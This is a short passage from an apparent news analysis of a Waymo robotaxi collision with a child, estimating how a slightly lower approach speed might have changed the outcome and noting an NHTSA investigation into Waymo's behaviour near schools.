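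That comparison assumes the human driver would also have approached at 17 miles per hour. On Waymo's figures, a car that approached at about 16 and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped just short of the point of impact. The calculation is rough, since a slower car would also have arrived later, when the girl was somewhere else. But it shows how much can depend on a car's speed before any hazard is visible. That speed depends partly on how the car's objective weighs progress against the risk of a child behind a parked car. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to the speed limit.
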